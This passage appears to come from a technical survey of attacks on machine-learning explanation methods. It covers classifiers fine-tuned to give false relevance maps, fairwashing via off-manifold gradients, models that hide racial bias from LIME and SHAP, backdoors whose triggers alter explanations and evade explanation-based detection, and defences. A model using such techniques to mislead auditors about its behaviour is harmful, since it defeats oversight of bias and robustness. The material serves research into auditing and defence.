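| Gradient of the loss | (−0.24, 0) | (−0.24, 0) |

The gradients of the malware score have a cosine of 0, although every attack that fools one detector fools the other.

Subtracting one score from another removes $h$. The loss gradient for an input of class $y$ escapes the problem too, because it is an average of such differences:

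$$\nabla\ell(x)=\sum_j p_j(x)\,\big(\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_y(x)\big)$$

Two models can output the same probabilities but have different explanations when the method explains one class's score before the softmax, as Integrated Gradients can. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because the two models' malware scores are different functions. Gradient alignment avoids the problem because it uses loss gradients. Detectors with a single malware score, like Drebin's, also avoid it because that score already acts as the difference between the two class scores.

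These gradients usually look meaningful, which is puzzling if training doesn't determine them. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a score also reflects how typical an image is of its class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 to strengthen this link, which lowered its accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. Its gradients became better at identifying pixels that the network didn't need. They were even better than an ordinary ResNet-18's own gradients at identifying pixels that the ordinary network didn't need. Two models trained on the same photographs might therefore have similar score gradients partly because of the photographs, even if their decisions depend on different things.

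A small change to a model's loss can greatly change the loss gradient. Adding a ripple $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change the gradient by $m\epsilon$, which is 10 when $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$. Almost the same attacks then succeed against both versions of the model, as in Black and colleagues' construction. Averaging the gradient over nearby inputs removes most of the ripple. Loss gradients also shrink towards zero when the model is confident, so small amounts of noise can dominate them. The gradient of the score difference doesn't shrink in this way.

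### Fine-tuning a model to change its explanations

Adding $h$ leaves the model's decisions the same everywhere. Several teams have trained models that keep their decisions only on ordinary data.

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned three ImageNet classifiers to give misleading relevance maps. Some altered networks had maps that highlighted the image border whatever the image showed, while others had maps that showed little relevance for the pixels that had previously mattered most. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. By the team's own thresholds, these changes succeeded on more than half of the test images in 17 of 18 combinations of network, explanation method and type of change. Swapping the explanations of elephant and fire engine images with each other was harder, and worked well on VGG-19 with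 one method but almost never on DenseNet-121.

Heo and colleagues tested whether the altered networks had really started to use different pixels. For one DenseNet-121, they removed pixels in order of relevance and measured the effect on the altered network's output. The original network's map still identified the pixels that the altered network relied on, while the altered network's own map did worse than a random order. Intervention tests like those used for shortcuts can therefore reveal that a map is false.

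They also altered an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its relevance moved to the border, but its accuracy under attack stayed about the same. Anyone comparing the relevance maps from before and after would have had reason to expect a change in robustness that hadn't happened.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why two classifiers can give the same scores on real data but have very different explanations. Real data usually fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Training fixes a model's scores there, but barely constrains how they change in directions that lead away from the data. If the data lie on a smooth $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space, then for any target explanation there is a classifier that agrees with the original on the whole surface and has a gradient close to the target. After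 rescaling, the mean squared difference between the gradient and the target is at most $d/D$. For a 20-dimensional surface in the space of 784-pixel images, this bound is 0.026.

The simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender, 0.1 on income and 0 on taxes paid. Taxes are always 40% of income, so $0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}$ is zero for every real applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision, but it changes the weights to $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$. The score now appears to depend mainly on the applicant's finances, and the cosine similarity between the new and original explanations is 0.04.

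The new explanation misleads someone checking for discrimination, but it is accurate for someone worried about attacks, because an applicant who understates their taxes by 0.01, in the example's units, gains 10 points from the altered model and nothing from the original.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along the data surface. In the loan example, both models then have the explanation $(0.9,\,0.086,\,0.034)$, so their cosine similarity is 1. Like the projection $P$ described earlier, this method predicts attacks correctly only if applicants can't falsify their taxes without changing other features.

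On three image datasets, they trained networks whose relevance maps showed the number 42 regardless of the input image. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and a single altered network produced these false maps under Gradient, Gradient\*Input and Integrated Gradients. The projected explanations were much harder to manipulate, even when someone trained a network specifically to do so. But estimating the data surface for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

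### Classifiers that treat LIME's and SHAP's copies differently

LIME and SHAP use altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike any real input. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers that follow one rule on realistic inputs and another on such copies. The first rule used only race or gender, and the second used one or more innocuous features. The table shows how often the explanations failed to rank race or gender first when the second rule used a single feature.

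| Dataset | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Agreement with the biased rule (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The classifiers built to mislead LIME followed the biased rule on every real input in the test data. LIME's explanations still made them hard to tell from a classifier that used only the innocuous feature, although the two decide real cases by unrelated rules. The classifiers built to mislead SHAP are less convincing examples. On Communities and Crime, a quarter of the classifier's decisions on real inputs departed from the biased rule, presumably because it mistook those inputs for copies, so its innocuous explanation may have been partly true.

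The deception depends on the classifier telling copies from real inputs. On COMPAS, it badly misled LIME once the component that tells them apart reached an F1 score of about 0.8. It began to mislead SHAP at about 0.45, but the effect grew only gradually. The classifiers built to mislead LIME didn't mislead SHAP, so using both helps an auditor. These experiments used small tables and one-feature rules, and a complicated detector may be harder to hide. In principle, though, a supplier could use the same approach to make a fragile detector look robust, or to put a large Zest distance between a copied model and its original.

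### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers in which the trigger changes the explanation as well as the decision.

With the trigger present, these classifiers labelled at least 99.6% of images from other classes as "automobile". In two of the three variants, the relevance map closely matched a pattern the team had chosen in advance. The third variant's map was meant to show the opposite of the original explanation, but it matched its target much less closely. Without the trigger, accuracy was between 91% and 92%, about the same as the original model's 91.9%.

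Comparing a backdoored classifier of this kind with a clean one on ordinary images may reveal very little. Grad-CAM, which uses one of the network's late layers to mark relevant regions, produced nearly the same maps for both, with mean squared differences of 0.04 to 0.10. The plain Gradient maps differed more, by 0.48 to 0.63. Whether that larger difference would reveal the backdoor depends on how much retraining alone changes the maps.

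Noppel and colleagues also trained classifiers that change their decision when the trigger appears but keep the original explanation. These classifiers evaded methods that look for backdoors by inspecting explanations. The researchers consider this attack pointless for malware, because a verdict of "harmless" next to a list of malicious features would make an analyst suspicious. Their Android detector instead labels malware with the trigger as harmless, and its explanation gives high relevance to the malware's harmless features.

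### Defences

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on attacks of this kind and on attacks on fairness measures. One common defence is to average the explanations from several methods, since an attacker has often targeted only one. The methods need to be of different kinds, though, because three gradient-based methods all gave misleading explanations of one of the networks that Anders and colleagues altered.

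Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image also makes deception harder. To get a convincing false map with this method, Heo and colleagues had to give up about 10 percentage points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones), a loss that a customer would probably notice.

Other defences address particular attacks. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) focuses on backdoors that alter explanations, and its defence centres on batch normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal values using averages stored during training. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a way to keep LIME and SHAP from being deceived, using the COMPAS experiment as its reference. For a buyer who can query the model, a simpler check is to run intervention tests with realistic edits.

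### What Integrated Gradients and SHAP can't reveal

Models with similar explanations can behave differently even when nobody has tampered with them. For a model with one feature, an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the feature's relevance to be $f(2)-f(0)$, so the relevance depends only on the scores at those two points. But if an attacker can change the feature by at most 0.5, only the scores for inputs between 1.5 and 2.5 matter to the attack.

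| Model | Integrated Gradients | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(2x,\,3-x)$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\min(1,\,x)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(1,\,5x-4)$ | 5 | 0 |

The first three models have the same relevance, but slightly lowering the feature lowers the first model's score, raises the second's and does not change the third's. The last two models behave identically near the input but have different relevances. The third is the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to show the advantage of Integrated Gradients over the plain Gradient, but for this attacker the plain Gradient's value of 0 is correct.

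If one model sums $x_i/2$ over all features and another sums $\min(2x_i,\,3-x_i)$, their Integrated Gradients vectors at $(2,\dots,2)$ have a cosine of 1, but their gradients there have a cosine of −1. The small changes that best lower one model's score therefore raise the other's.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a general result. It covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the relevance it would have under its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

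- The feature can vary around the input, and the baseline puts some weight outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any chosen behaviour inside that range, continued outside it by straight pieces. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behaviours.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the score rises or falls with a feature near the input and decides by looking at the explanation. Let the sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models whose score falls, and the specificity the lowest over all models whose score rises. Then

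$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1.$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the model already reaches 1. The proof works like the table. For any behaviour near the input and any relevance value, some model has both, because we can adjust the model's behaviour further from the input to produce that value.

This describes the worst case, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found errors in the average case. For models of the form $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the relevance is wrong between a quarter and half of the time, under mild conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain Gradient and LIME did much better on some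 of the tabular datasets but not on images, where the features were single pixels.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that assigning relevance to individual features fails even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes assigning relevance to groups of features instead.

The theorem undermines predictions about small changes when those predictions rest only on Integrated Gradients or SHAP. For example, the similar-looking maps that Awad and colleagues report for robust image classifiers can't establish that the classifiers respond alike to small attacks. The theorem also makes it less surprising that the CADEX attack so often changed features with a SHAP value of zero.

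The theorem doesn't apply to Drebin's linear detectors, because a linear model can't behave one way near the input and another way further away. It also doesn't cover features that are only ever 0 or 1, so it doesn't affect the evenness results for the curved SVM. Distances based on LIME are excluded because LIME isn't complete. The theorem doesn't cover gradient alignment either, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain Gradient can reliably detect whether a score is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. Measured correlations between explanations and attacks can still hold for the models in a study, but the theorem is a reason not to assume they hold for other models.

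### Querying the model directly

Someone who wants to know whether a feature affects the score can simply change it and look. Suppose the score can't change faster than $L$ per unit, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least $\epsilon$ as the feature moves over a range of length $\delta$. A score that moves by $\epsilon$ somewhere in the range has to stay away from its starting value over a stretch of roughly $2\epsilon/L$. Each randomly chosen value therefore has a chance of about $2\epsilon/(L\delta)$ of revealing the effect. With $n$ queries, Bilodeau and colleagues obtain a specificity of 1 and

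$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\Big(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

If each query has a 10% chance of detecting the behaviour, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 90%. The test does better than an explanation because it measures that behaviour rather than what the model does near a distant baseline.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In one of their examples, checking ten pixels of a watermark takes roughly 20,000 queries, so testing every combination of Drebin's features is infeasible. An evasion attack searches for harmful changes instead of sampling at random. A successful attack proves that the weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't rule it out, because a better attack may still find it.

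### Training robust predictions and robust explanations separately

Attackers can also alter an input so that its explanation changes while the decision stays the same. Earlier work suggested that models which resist this also resist evasion attacks, which would make stable explanations a sign of a robust classifier. *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by adding a term to adversarial training that either rewarded or penalised explanations that stay the same under noise.

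They then altered images to make their explanations resemble those of other images, and measured the squared distance that remained between the explanations. They consider an explanation more robust if the remaining distance is larger. The table gives their results for two networks on CIFAR-10, using Gradient\*Input. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the remaining distance by the distance before the attack.

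| Network and training | Accuracy under evasion attack | Distance left ($\times10^{-7}$) | Share of distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, adversarial training only | 35.1% | 6.9 | 41% |
| Small network, stability rewarded | 35.3% | 1.3 | 36% |
| Small network, stability penalised | 34.9% | 7.6 | 40% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training only | 29.1% | 21.9 | 68% |
| ResNet-18, stability rewarded | 29.7% | 8.0 | 67% |
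| ResNet-18, stability penalised | 29.3% | 36.3 | 52% |

Accuracy under attack hardly changed, while the remaining distance varied up to sixfold for the small network. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly correlated. Their Fashion-MNIST results are less clear, because accuracy under attack also changed. The small network was also more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones, which suggests a problem with that test.

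The distance is also a doubtful measure because it depends on the size of the relevance values. Dividing every value by 10 divides the distance by 100 without making the attack more successful. A network can also easily satisfy a term that rewards stability by shrinking the values, which may be why rewarding stability seemed to make explanations less robust. When the distance is measured as a share of its starting value, the results for the small network barely differ. For the ResNet-18, penalising stability still made the explanation easier to move, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 39%.

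The score-shift argument shows more clearly that a model's explanations need not reflect its behaviour, at least when they explain a class's score. Adding $h(x)=c\cdot x-f_1(x)$ to every score, for some fixed vector $c$, changes the score for class 1 to $c\cdot x$. The gradient of this score is $c$ at every input, so no attack can change the plain Gradient explanation for that class. All the probabilities stay the same, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before.
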